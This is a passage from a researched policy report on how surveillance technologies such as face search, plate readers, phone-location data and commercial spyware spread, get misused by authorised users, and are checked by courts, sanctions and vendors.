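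The dispute over whether the law applies to Clearview at all has lasted longer in Britain. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the privacy regulator, fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction. In October 2025 a higher tribunal upheld three of the regulator's four grounds of appeal and sent the case back for a decision on the fine, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview then got permission to appeal, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026.

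The dispute is about what counts as monitoring. UK data protection law covers a foreign company if its handling of personal data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. Clearview argues that its technology doesn't monitor behaviour, and that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (2026). The Upper Tribunal had already held in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) that monitoring doesn't require a human to be watching, and that the law also covers a company whose data handling relates to monitoring by someone else, such as a police customer.

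Clearview also argues that work for foreign governments falls outside the law. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports the response of the campaign group Privacy International, which says only states can claim that protection. If Clearview wins, selling only to governments would help shield it from British regulation. It already has a similar advantage in Illinois, whose law exempts government contractors, though the settlement suspends that exemption for Clearview within the state for five years. The company therefore has legal reasons to keep its police-only policy, whatever it thinks about the dangers of selling more widely.

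The British case could matter more than the size of the fine suggests. If Clearview had to obey a deletion order, it would lose part of the database that makes its service valuable, whereas limits on who can buy the service leave the database intact.

### PimEyes

None of these measures stopped another company from offering face search to everyone. Two programmers in Poland developed PimEyes, a website that lets anyone upload a picture of a face and see where else that face appears online. It can find pictures that people didn't know existed, such as someone else's restaurant photograph that shows them in the background. The company's rules allow users to search only for themselves, but a user can upload a stranger's picture as easily as their own.

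PimEyes independently replicated Clearview's face search, but with an important weakness in its coverage of social media. Clearview has gathered pictures from social media, where people post under their own names, while PimEyes has mostly searched other websites. People with few photographs outside social media are therefore harder to find on PimEyes. The difference may not matter to a stalker whose target has a staff page at work or appears in a local news story. Allyn reports that stalkers have already used this kind of technology.

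### FindFace and Moscow's cameras

In Russia, the public used face search first and the state adopted it later. In February 2016, NtechLab launched FindFace, an app that matched a photograph of a stranger to profiles on VKontakte, the country's largest social network. Within about two months it had half a million users. That spring, members of an online forum used it to identify women who had appeared in pornography, then harassed the women and their families.

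FindFace appeared less than five years after Schmidt said that Google had withheld its version. That gap is a fair measure of how long restraint by the large American firms kept such a tool from the general public, at least in one country.

NtechLab closed the public app in 2018 and concentrated on governments and businesses. Moscow used the company's software to search for faces in footage from the city's huge camera network. Closing the app ended one kind of misuse, but the software gave officials a more powerful tool, since a camera network shows where people have been as well as who they are.

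Access to the cameras then leaked too. In 2020 Anna Kuznetsova, a volunteer for the Russian digital rights group Roskomsvoboda, answered an online advertisement and paid about $200 for a search on her own face. She received a list of places where the cameras had apparently recorded her over the previous month. The seller presumably had a login or knew an official who did. If an official ran the search for money, an approved user was misusing the system. One purchase doesn't show how many people used the service, but the advertisement suggests that the seller expected regular customers.

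### Smart glasses

Two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed in 2024 that identifying strangers by face required little new technology. They combined Meta's camera glasses with the face search engine PimEyes, a language model and public directories of personal information. Their system could find a stranger's probable name, and sometimes a home address, while the wearer was still nearby. They withheld the code and published advice on how people could remove themselves from the databases.

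They mainly made identifying a stranger faster and more convenient. Anyone could already have photographed a stranger with a phone and done the searches by hand, though the stranger would have been more likely to notice. The demonstration also depended on public access to PimEyes and the directories, so the companies that run them could have made it much harder to repeat by restricting access.

Meta has moved closer to releasing face recognition. Huang and Perloff of *The Information* link the change to less aggressive regulators in Washington in *Meta Renews Work on Facial Recognition Tech as Privacy Worries Fade*. In June 2026, WIRED found code for an unreleased feature called NameTag in the app for Meta's glasses. The feature did not appear to be switched on, and Meta said it was only exploring the technology (Horne, 2026, *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along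 than you realize*). The code turned faces seen by the glasses into biometric signatures. It had been in the app since January, and Meta removed it a day after WIRED's report but denied that the two were related (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*).

Meta has not given up the idea of facial recognition in its glasses. Bosworth said in July that the company was exploring several uses, including help for people with impaired vision (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). Blind people have a strong reason to want glasses that name whoever has just walked in, and a blanket refusal to release the technology denies them that. By October, US senators were asking Meta how it would limit the "serious" privacy risks of its glasses (Dent, 2026, *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses*).

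Smart glasses that recognised only the wearer's friends would be much less dangerous than glasses that identified strangers by searching the internet. But they would still put a camera and face-matching software on millions of people's faces, and users sometimes disable a device's safeguards. Horne notes that some people already turn off the light that warns others when their glasses are recording.

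### Which barrier held?

The difficulty of building face search was the weakest barrier to its spread. Clearview developed its service in 2017 and raised its first $1 million or so from investors in July 2018. Two people started PimEyes. Collecting billions of photographs takes some money and persistence, but the photographs were already on websites that a crawler could reach.

Legal action curbed Clearview's private sales in the United States, where a court could enforce the result. The Illinois statute was also unusual in letting private groups sue without waiting for a regulator. Large fines in Europe have had much less effect on Clearview, which says it has no office there and disputes that the law applies. An order against Clearview also doesn't stop PimEyes from selling subscriptions.

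Vendor policy is harder to judge. Clearview's stated policy was false when Ton-That announced it, and became credible only once a court order backed it. Google and Meta did withhold their own tools, Google for more than a decade, but their restraint did not keep face search from the public.

Far fewer people can identify a stranger than if Facebook had offered face search to its users, though this comparison is only probable. Facebook could have provided it free in an app people were already using, with a collection of named photographs that no start-up could match. PimEyes users have to know that the site exists, go to it and usually pay for useful results. That protection lasts only while the large companies choose to provide it, and Meta's app was already on 50 million phones when WIRED found the NameTag code.

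## Do police services leak when the vendor hosts them?

Hosted police services do leak, but rarely in the way that exploits do. In the cases below, people with legitimate accounts looked up former partners, lent out passwords or resold their access, and criminals posed as police officers by email. No outsider is known to have taken a working copy of the service in these cases.

Vendor-hosted police services are the closest parallel to structured access. An officer who leaves the force can't copy the service to a portable drive, the way Peter Williams took Trenchant's exploits. A thief who gets an officer's password can use the service only until somebody cancels the login. The vendor can log every search, as Clearview does, but the account and request in a log don't prove who was typing or why.

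### Phone-location lookups

Mobile carriers know roughly where each phone on their network is, because they need this to connect calls. Until 2019 the large American carriers sold access to that information. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) against T-Mobile, the carrier sold access to two firms called aggregators, which resold it to companies that wanted to locate phones. In all, 75 companies had access. Each described its purpose in a questionnaire, and T-Mobile gave every approved purpose an ID that went with each request. The companies had to get the phone owner's consent, but T-Mobile did not itself check that they had.

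Securus Technologies, which provides phone services to prisons, had approval for a service connected with inmates' collect calls. It used the access it had for that service to sell location lookups to police and prison officials, without the phone owners' knowledge. An official entered a phone number, uploaded a document and ticked a box certifying that the document authorised the search. The system then gave the location immediately, whatever the document said.

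Cory Hutcheson, a Missouri sheriff, uploaded his health and car insurance policies and pages from training materials to Securus. He made thousands of requests and located hundreds of people without legal authority. Anyone at Securus who opened the files would have seen that something was wrong, but the public learned of the abuse from the New York Times in May 2018. Hutcheson pleaded guilty to federal charges that November and received six months in prison.

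T-Mobile's records could not have exposed him, because Securus sent its police lookups under the ID for inmate calls, which left T-Mobile "no way" to tell them from approved requests. The same thing had happened in 2017, when T-Mobile learned from a third party that a company approved to help people find lost phones was secretly tracking phones for bail bond firms.

In another case, made public in January 2019, a reporter for the news site Motherboard paid a bounty hunter $300 to locate a phone. The access used to find it came from T-Mobile through an aggregator and a company called MicroBilt. T-Mobile had assessed its aggregators in 2016 and 2018, and says it found both times that they were obtaining consent properly.

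Securus and Hutcheson were approved users who misused their access. The bounty hunter's lookup was closer to diversion, because resellers had passed the service to buyers whom T-Mobile never approved. Hosting does little to prevent this if the host sells through middlemen, because the host then knows only its first customer and has to trust what that customer says about later buyers.

The offenders lost access within a day or so of reporters naming them, but the wider programme ran for another 275 days after the New York Times article. The FCC found that all four large carriers had kept selling location data without reasonable safeguards after learning of the sheriff's abuse.

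In April 2024 the FCC fined T-Mobile about $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint $12 million. The carriers paid, then challenged the fines in court. One appeals court threw out AT&T's fine, and two others upheld the rest. On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the FCC by eight votes to one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026).

The ruling may make such fines harder to collect. The court upheld the FCC's procedure because the agency's orders don't oblige anyone to pay until the government has won a jury trial. The next company fined can refuse to pay and wait to see whether the Justice Department sues within five years.

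### Flock's licence-plate network

Flock Safety sells roadside cameras that photograph passing cars and read their licence plates. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) reports that the company has 140,000 active users and more than 120,000 cameras, which record 20 billion plate scans a month. An officer can enter a plate number to see where and when the cameras recorded the car, and can ask for an alert the next time the car passes a camera. Flock doesn't require a warrant, and each police agency decides which of its staff get a login.

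Most agencies also share their data. A letter to the Federal Trade Commission from Senator Wyden's office (2025) says that about 75% of Flock's police customers had joined its national search. Anyone with a password from a small-town police department can therefore search records from much of the country.

According to the letter, criminals had used malware to steal the passwords of at least 35 Flock customer accounts, and a security researcher had found what seemed to be Flock accounts for sale on a Russian-language crime forum. 404 Media's *Flock Logins Exposed In Malware Infections, Senator Asks FTC to Investigate* describes similar finds. Flock offered a second login check, such as a code sent to the user's phone, but did not require it. The company said that only about 3% of its police customers did not use it. Neither the letter nor the article documents a search that an intruder made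 with a stolen password, so the passwords may so far have been mostly exposed rather than used.

Login sharing is better documented. In Palos Heights, Illinois, a federal drug agent ran several searches through a local detective's account, and the detective confirmed that members of their task force commonly used his login. The police department switched on the second login check only after a reporter discovered this. In Indianapolis, prosecutors have charged an officer with tracking his ex-wife more than 1,000 times using a colleague's login. When someone uses another person's login, the log records the search under the wrong name, which makes it worse than an incomplete log.

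An officer can also lend out the service without giving anyone a password. San Francisco's police found in a routine audit in May 2026 that a regional intelligence centre had searched the city's Flock data 299 times in about a year for federal and out-of-state agencies, which state law forbids. The police then cut off access. Techdirt's *Cops Continue To Prove They Can’t Be Trusted With Surveillance Tech* (2026) blames the city's own officers, but it quotes a police statement that the intelligence centre ran the searches. Flock replied that no software fault or unauthorised access was involved. That seems correct, but the difficulty is that the centre used a valid account to make ordinary requests on other agencies' behalf.

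Officers sometimes use these services on behalf of someone other than a police agency. San Jose, for example, fired an officer who had allegedly tracked a domestic violence victim for her abuser.

### Officers who tracked their partners

The Washington Post counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had accused of or charged with misusing licence-plate readers, 46 of whom used Flock. In 26 cases, investigators said the officers had targeted wives, girlfriends, exes, the exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet.

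Marci Bakely, who lives in Georgia, could not work out how her former boyfriend knew where she had been. She had a mechanic search her car for trackers three times. In July 2024 the former boyfriend, the police chief of a nearby town, told her that he had used Flock and said it had been a single lapse. Public search logs later showed about 600 searches for her plate and her daughter's over about 13 months, many of them between midnight and four in the morning. A judge refused her a restraining order because she couldn't prove that the tracking was continuing. The search log would have proved it, but she had no access to it. State investigators arrested the chief in November 2025, and he died before trial.

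The harm in such cases has included stalking. A Kansas police lieutenant named the day-care centre whose location his estranged wife had kept hidden from him. He pleaded guilty to computer crime and stalking and received 18 months' probation. A California jury convicted a former deputy of stalking, unlawful access to data and other charges, and he received six years in prison.

### Logs that nobody read

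All of these searches left a record. *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, a list by the Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm, includes dozens of cases. Internal investigations first uncovered only a few of them, and most came to light because the victim complained. The Albany case below comes from The Washington Post, and the other four from the institute's list.

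| Place | Alleged personal searches | How they came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | Nearly 180 in two months | The targets looked up their own plates on a website that collects public Flock logs |
| Pinellas County, Florida | 300 | Reporters noticed odd patterns in the public logs |
| Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | Thousands over several years | A reporter asked the sheriff's office about them |
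| Little Rock, Arkansas | 28 in ten days | The police department's audit |
| Albany, Georgia | Number not given; five officers fired | Flock's automatic audit feature |

Abuse lasted ten days in Little Rock, but it went on for years in one of the places where a reporter uncovered it. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but nothing in the technology would have prevented Jefferson Parish from finding the searches as early as Little Rock did.

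The logs take some effort to interpret because officers often give no useful reason for a search. In Norfolk, Virginia, officers entered "cj", "stolen" or "inv" as the reason for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years, according to the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed. In Joplin, Missouri, campaigners who obtained the logs said officers had linked fewer than 3% of searches to a criminal case.

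Flock says its logs allowed police to catch these officers. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, says misuse is inevitable and the company's job is to provide a way to find it afterwards. He has said the Georgia police chief "was going to do this, one way or another". David Ulevitch, a partner at one of Flock's investors, says about 40 officers would have escaped discipline without Flock.

Much of this is true. An officer who follows a former girlfriend in a patrol car may leave no evidence, but the Flock log can record the time of each search to the minute, and prosecutors have built cases on it. But Ulevitch's claim assumes that the officers would have stalked these women just as much without the cameras. The Georgia chief, who worked 15 miles from Bakely's home, would have had to spend much of the year in his car to learn what he learned from 600 searches.

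The logs also seem to have deterred very few of the people in these cases. Officers searched for the same plate hundreds or thousands of times, usually under their own names, which suggests they didn't expect anyone to check. A Florida officer who lost his job over 192 improper searches told The Washington Post that his colleagues misused the system too and that the department didn't audit it enough. His chief replied that the department had checked and found only one offender.

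In April 2026 Flock introduced an optional feature that scans an agency's searches for suspicious patterns, such as repeated queries about one car or searches by officers who are off duty. By August about one agency in four had turned it on. Agencies can also require a case number for each search. Jay Stanley of the ACLU wants that to be standard because it makes lying harder. Officers could still lie, as the officer in Evansville who misused Clearview did by typing in real case numbers.

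Langley told Forbes in 2025 that it wasn't Flock's job "to police the police". The company has since moved some way from that position. It announced new auditing controls in August 2026 (Duffy, 2026, *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*). In December it promised a product with stronger guardrails while cutting 28% of its staff (Roebuck, 2026, *Flock cuts 28% of its workforce, plans new safeguards against misuse*). A Georgia sheriff whose own audit led to firings said that law enforcement had failed, but also that "as a company, Flock failed from the beginning" (CBS News, *Georgia sheriff criticizes Flock after audit ends with deputies fired*).

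Some critics want police to get a judge's warrant for each search, so that the check comes before any harm instead of after it. Christian Quinn, a former police commander who now advises technology vendors, objects that police often need a plate's location urgently. An exception for emergencies might meet that objection, but police would then have to decide what counts as an emergency.

### Who can close the account

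Closing an account ends access immediately and takes little effort. Milwaukee's police department withdrew most of its officers' access to Flock after one of them resigned over alleged stalking. Henrico County, Virginia, ended access for its fire marshals, whom state law prohibits from using the system. Neither Apple nor Trenchant could have dealt with a stolen exploit so easily.

The people with the power to close an account may be the ones abusing it. Bakely asked The Washington Post, "who do you turn the chief of police in to?" In Idaho, a prosecutor complained to the state attorney general about a sheriff, who over the following weeks looked up his wife's car several times a day. The sheriff said he was testing the system's reliability, and the attorney general decided he could not prove a crime. In Milwaukee, an internal-affairs detective had been investigating another officer's misuse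 of Flock. Prosecutors have charged the detective with misconduct that included misusing Flock himself.

Flock runs the service and could close any of these accounts itself, but it has mostly left that decision to its customers, who pay for the service.

An agency may not know which accounts can access its data. In August 2026 Pflugerville, Texas, covered its cameras after a resident's public records request revealed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorised access to the city's data.

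### Fraudulent emergency requests

Police can also get data from companies where they have no account. Normally they need a subpoena or a warrant, but if a life is in danger, they can send an emergency data request, and the company may hand over a customer's details without the usual reviews. To judge whether the request is genuine, the company often has little more than the sender's email address and the look of the paperwork.

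The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) warns that criminals have been breaking into government email accounts and using them to send companies false emergency data requests. One seller on a criminal forum offered government email addresses and real stolen subpoenas. Another claimed to control addresses from more than 25 countries. In some requests, the sender said that a person would suffer greatly or die unless the company answered immediately.

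Stealing access this way takes unusually little effort, because the criminal only has to break into the mailbox of somebody the company trusts, not into the company that holds the data. The United States alone has roughly 18,000 police agencies, and a company can't secure their email for them. That is why the FBI also addressed its advice to police departments and governments worldwide (Krebs on Security, 2024).

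The evidence doesn't show how often false requests succeed. Much of it comes from criminals advertising their own services, who have reason to exaggerate. The FBI gives no count of successful requests, but it does describe one that failed. PayPal refused a false request that cited a child-trafficking investigation and included a case number and a legal code.

PayPal refused, but the Securus system accepted a sheriff's car insurance policy as a court order. The FBI recommends that companies examine the documents and, if in doubt, contact the authority that supposedly sent them. A phone call to a number the company already has would defeat most impostors. But calling takes time, and delaying a genuine request about a kidnapped child could do terrible harm, so companies can't simply treat every urgent request as suspect.

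Logs are less useful here than in the Flock cases, because the company's records would show a request from a real police address, and the officer who uses that address may not know the request was sent.

### Wiretaps built into the phone network

An intruder can also bypass the approved users and take over the host's equipment. Many countries require phone companies to be able to tap calls under a court order, so the machines that route calls have a function for copying them. An intruder who controls that function can listen to calls without tampering with anyone's phone.

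In 2004 and 2005 unknown intruders used the interception function in Vodafone's Greek network to tap more than 100 phones, including that of the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis. The function had arrived with a software update, but Vodafone had not bought the separate system that phone companies use to manage and record authorised taps. The intruders switched on the function with their own hidden software, so auditors had no ordinary record of the taps to review.

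Engineers from Ericsson, which made the equipment, found the tapping software by accident in March 2005 while investigating why some text messages had failed to arrive. Vodafone quickly removed it, which stopped the tapping but also took away investigators' best chance of tracing the people listening.

Nearly twenty years later, hackers got into American phone companies. The United States links them to the Chinese government, which denies involvement. The press reported in autumn 2024 that the group, known as Salt Typhoon, had reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. In November the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that the hackers had copied some information about law enforcement's surveillance requests. The hackers had also stolen call records and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. By the end of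 the year the White House had counted nine American companies among the victims.

The list of surveillance requests could be more useful to a foreign intelligence service than the calls, because it might show which of the service's agents the Americans had identified.

In both intrusions, outsiders took control of the service instead of logging in as a user, so neither quite fits the category of stolen access, and cancelling police passwords would have stopped neither group. Both show the risk of keeping a powerful tool in one place. An intruder inside the phone company may get what every police force could see, whereas a stolen Flock password gives an intruder only what one officer could see.

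### How common is misuse?

Police misused databases long before Flock existed. In 2016 the Associated Press collected records from state agencies and big-city police departments for 2013 to 2015. It found more than 325 cases in which an officer or employee was fired, was suspended or resigned over database misuse, and more than 250 that ended in a reprimand or another light penalty. The databases were mostly older systems holding information such as driving records and criminal histories. The count includes only people who were caught and disciplined, so a department that never checked for misuse would have added nothing to it.

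The Washington Post's 46 cases come to about one for every 3,000 of Flock's 140,000 active users, and Flock's defenders point to how low that is. Ulevitch calls the number "infinitesimally small". But the same objection applies to this count, and later audits suggest that it was much too low. More agencies began to audit their officers during the summer of 2026, as the scandal grew. *3 more Georgia police officers fired over alleged Flock camera misuse* (Abusaid and Rolfes, 2026) reports that one audit found three offenders in Fayetteville, a small city in Georgia. Three employees in nearby Coweta County resigned during another audit. By September, the Institute for Justice's wider database had reached 197 incidents, though that total includes camera errors and wrongful stops.

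The new cases vary in seriousness. Some of the Fayetteville officers had allegedly looked up their own plates, which breaks the rules but is much less serious than stalking. Audits that catch every offender will find many more people who were curious or bored, so the typical case will look milder as the count rises.

San Francisco's audit gives a rate per search instead of per officer. The 299 improper searches made up 0.005% of the total, which implies about six million searches in a year. But the audit reported searches made for the wrong agencies, so it might have missed an officer who looked up an ex-wife under a plausible pretext. Even a determined stalker would also barely change a rate per search. If Bakely's former boyfriend had run his 600 searches on San Francisco's network that year, they would have been about 0.01% of the total.

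## Which controls on surveillance tools reduced leakage?

Software fixes have the clearest record, because a fix makes an exploit useless on every updated phone, no matter who has a copy of the exploit. Blacklists, sanctions and lawsuits have cost particular spyware companies money, but it is much harder to show that they reduced the number of people under surveillance. The voluntary codes have had no visible effect so far.

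Spyware usually runs on the customer's own equipment, so its vendor has less control over its use than Clearview, which could carry out its 2022 settlement by closing accounts. Governments, courts and phone makers have mostly had to restrict spyware sales, act against vendors or protect victims' phones.

### Export licences

Export licensing mainly guards against diversion, since officials can block a sale to a buyer who seems likely to pass the tool on. It can also limit misuse if officials block sales to governments with a record of misuse.

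Many countries base their lists of goods that need a licence on those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive civilian technology. In December 2013 its members added to the lists the systems that operators use to build, deliver and control intrusion software. Each state decides how to apply the lists, because the arrangement isn't a treaty. American security researchers objected that the wording would cover their routine sharing of software flaws and malware samples, and the United States didn't bring its own version into force until 2022. Israel isn't a member but says it follows the lists.

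The European Union went further in 2021. Its rules can require a licence even for an unlisted surveillance product if the authorities warn the exporter that the buyer may use it for repression or serious human rights abuses. Exporters must also tell the authorities if their own checks suggest this risk. But national officials still decide whether to require a licence, and Landi found in 2024 that vendors were taking advantage of European states that ignored violations. Landi rated export restrictions on spyware as "underdeveloped" in both France and Britain, meaning that neither had a recorded case of action.

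Israel appears to have made the biggest change. In November 2021 the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that the Defense Ministry had cut its list of countries eligible to buy cyber tools from 102 to 37, dropping Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Mexico and Morocco. About three-quarters of the known buyer governments had used firms connected to Israel, so this could have stopped many sales. Nobody outside the ministry can say how many, because it doesn't publish its refusals. QuaDream, the vendor that had used a reseller to get around European rules, reportedly closed in April 2023, but researchers had exposed its spyware only days earlier, so the shorter list may not have caused the closure.

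The clearest case of enforcement comes from Germany. In 2023, Munich prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers with selling spyware to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence. The company had become insolvent the year before, while under investigation.

In March 2026 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Brockmann 2026) to explain how governments can apply such controls to these tools. Wassenaar's members had added the tools to the list more than twelve years earlier, so the need for a guide suggests that licensing officials had been applying the rules unevenly. *Zero Progress on Zero Days*, a history of attempts to control this trade (abstract in Schneier 2024, *On the Zero-Day Market*), recommends that countries aim export controls and sanctions at specific bad actors instead of particular technologies.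 The United States had started doing this in 2021.

### Blacklists, sanctions and lost customers

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO Group on its Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying listed firms without a licence. In theory, a vendor penalised for its customers' behaviour will choose them more carefully.

The listing very probably contributed to two setbacks for NSO. Within weeks, the credit-rating agency Moody's warned that the company might default on about $500 million of debt. In 2022 L3Harris, the parent company of Trenchant, gave up trying to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected. But we can't infer from either setback whether a police force in Mexico or Saudi Arabia used Pegasus any differently.

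President Biden's executive order of March 2023 sought to reduce demand instead, by restricting US agencies' use of commercial spyware that threatens national security or human rights. Landi recounts that when the order came out, the White House said at least fifty US officials had been targeted with spyware, so the government had its own reasons to want a smaller industry.

The order delayed one purchase by about eleven months. In September 2024 the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, signed a $2 million contract with Paragon. The White House soon paused the contract to check whether it complied with the order. ICE lifted the pause at the end of August 2025, under a new administration.

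Sanctions on Intellexa were harsher because they cut people and companies off from the American financial system. In March 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned Tal Dilian, Sara Hamou and five companies. That September it added five more people and the Aliada Group, a British Virgin Islands firm that had allegedly enabled tens of millions of dollars of transactions, according to ICIJ.

Researchers track Predator through its operators' internet servers. Recorded Future, a security company, saw activity fall sharply in 2024 and then return. SecurityWeek reports that the fall may have happened because sanctions and publicity hurt the business, or because Intellexa became better at avoiding detection. After activity returned, researchers found Predator in several countries, including Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Activity seemed to slow again in 2025, but The Record's *Researchers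 find Predator spyware is being used in several countries, including Iraq* warns that a change in how the operators name their web domains could be hiding an increase.

Counting visible servers is a poor way to measure the effect of sanctions, because a company under sanctions has a strong reason to hide its servers. The count could fall even if every customer kept using the company's products as before. Trade records are harder to disguise. Recorded Future (2025) used them to identify a company that had helped ship Intellexa's products to clients, at least once directly to the end user. It also found signs that firms in Kazakhstan and the Philippines had been importing the products.

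On 30 December 2025 the Treasury removed three of the seven people from the sanctions list: Hamou, Merom Harpaz and Andrea Gambazzi. Bloomberg Government's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on ‘Predator’ Spyware* (2025) describes this as a partial reversal of the first US sanctions over alleged misuse of spyware. The Treasury called it part of "the normal administrative process", according to The Hacker News (2025). Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) complained in a letter that the administration had not acted on a bipartisan request for a briefing, and cited a report that Intellexa was evading the restrictions. The court in Athens convicted Hamou eight weeks after the Treasury removed her from the list.

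In October 2025, NSO Group confirmed that American investors had bought a controlling stake, and David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, became its executive chairman the following month. The blacklisting may have forced the sale, but new ownership doesn't necessarily mean that NSO sells to different customers. The new owners are also better placed to lobby Washington to end the blacklisting, which was still in place in June 2026.

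### WhatsApp v. NSO Group

WhatsApp sued NSO Group in October 2019, alleging that NSO had used WhatsApp's servers that spring to deliver Pegasus to about 1,400 users. The suit addressed misuse by governments by targeting the vendor, which was easier to take to court than its customers. NSO argued that it shared those customers' legal immunity because it had acted as their agent. A US appeals court rejected that argument in November 2021. One judge called it an "easy case" because licensing Pegasus and providing technical support didn't make NSO immune, according to Insurance Journal's *US Court Rejects Israeli Firm’s Immunity From Facebook Suit Over Malware* (2021).

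In late 2024 the trial judge, Phyllis Hamilton, found NSO liable. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages. That October, Hamilton reduced the punitive damages to $4 million and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users (CyberScoop, *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*). The final judgment was $4,447,190 (Mealey's, *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit*, 2025), little more than twice what Peter Williams's Russian broker agreed to pay for a single tool.

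NSO had more to fear from the injunction, telling the court that losing access to WhatsApp could "put NSO's entire enterprise at risk", in a filing quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Hamilton refused in December to suspend the injunction during the appeal, writing that NSO had not shown a strong likelihood of winning on liability, according to MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction against installing Pegaus spyware* (2025). The appeal covers liability, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

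The injunction soon proved hard to enforce. In June 2026 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, asked the court to hold NSO in contempt. It said WhatsApp had disrupted new NSO-linked attempts to trick users into clicking malicious links (The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026)). The evidence came from one Meta investigator, who had found 23 new WhatsApp accounts whose technical and behavioural patterns Meta associated with NSO's testing. WhatsApp wouldn't say exactly how he had found them, because that would teach spyware companies how to hide.

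On 16 October Judge Hamilton denied WhatsApp's bid to hold NSO in contempt, for lack of "clear and convincing evidence". WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail it gave, according to *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026). Apple dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 because continuing risked exposing security information. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would bring "complete impunity for the spyware industry".

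The ruling establishes only that WhatsApp failed to prove a violation of the injunction, not that NSO obeyed it. WhatsApp had to choose between revealing its methods and weakening its case, much like the American prosecutors who gave up strong cases to avoid discussing the Stingray. A court might ease the problem by examining the methods in private, though NSO's lawyers would want to see them too.

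The injunction covers only WhatsApp, so even full compliance would leave other ways into a phone. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) reports that someone hacked a Serbian student activist with Pegasus between December 2025 and January 2026, after the injunction. Investigators have not said that the attack went through WhatsApp.

Lawsuits are also slow. WhatsApp won its final judgment six years after the attacks, about as long as the FCC took to fine the phone carriers for selling location data. People who sue the governments that spied on them have a harder time. Victims in Europe face years of litigation and get few answers because governments plead national security, according to *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini, 2026).

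### When vendors cut off customers

A vendor can punish misuse much faster than a court can, if it knows about the misuse and its customer needs it.

Cellebrite, an Israeli company, makes equipment that unlocks phones and copies their contents. In December 2024 Amnesty International reported that Serbian police had used it to open the phones of journalists and activists, and that the authorities had then installed spyware called NoviSpy. Amnesty later found that police had used Cellebrite's equipment on a student protester's phone nine days after that report. In late February 2025, about ten weeks after the report, Cellebrite announced that it had stopped the Serbian customers concerned from using its products. The public evidence had come from Amnesty rather than from the company's own checks.

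Losing Cellebrite may have made the authorities' work harder, but they seem to have kept targeting activists. In September 2026 investigators announced that they had found a new version of NoviSpy on two devices. One infection followed a police interview in which officers took a student's phone, and Amnesty's Donncha Ó Cearbhaill told Starks that the evidence pointed to infections by the authorities during detention. It isn't publicly known how the officers got into the phones this time. They might have used another company's equipment or made the owners unlock their phones.

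According to the Italian parliamentary committee, each use of Paragon's Graphite spyware creates a log on a server that the customer controls and Paragon can't see. Paragon therefore needed the customer's help to investigate misuse. It said it had offered the Italian authorities a way to check whether anyone had used Graphite against the journalist Francesco Cancellato, and ended its contracts with Italy when they declined. Press reports dated the break to early February 2025, within days of WhatsApp's warnings to the victims, though the Italian side disputes this account.

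If Paragon's version is right, a vendor can enforce its terms without watching every operation, but it needs somebody else to make a credible complaint first. It can then demand to see the logs and treat a refusal as grounds for ending the contract.

How much NSO can see is also in dispute. The company has said for years that it can't see what its customers collect. In early December 2026, Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that NSO had access to data from Pegasus, as prosecutors charged nine people over surveillance under the previous government (Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). That government reportedly targeted almost 600 people. If Tusk is right, NSO could have noticed the abuse itself, which would undermine its main excuse, and Poland's intelligence services would have been sharing their secrets with a foreign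 company. That risk is presumably why careful agencies prefer spyware that the vendor can't inspect, so the customers most able to insist on privacy are the hardest to supervise.

Cutting off a customer doesn't always disable the product. The chief executive of Memento Labs, Hacking Team's successor, said one client kept using products the company had meant to retire, according to Recorded Future's *Intellexa’s Global Corporate Web*. A remote kill switch would solve this, and human rights groups have asked for them to be mandatory.

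### The Pall Mall Process

They made that request in the Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic effort that Britain and France began in 2024. It covers spyware, exploits and hacking for hire, and tries to address every way they spread, from careless licensing to government hackers taking their skills into private business.

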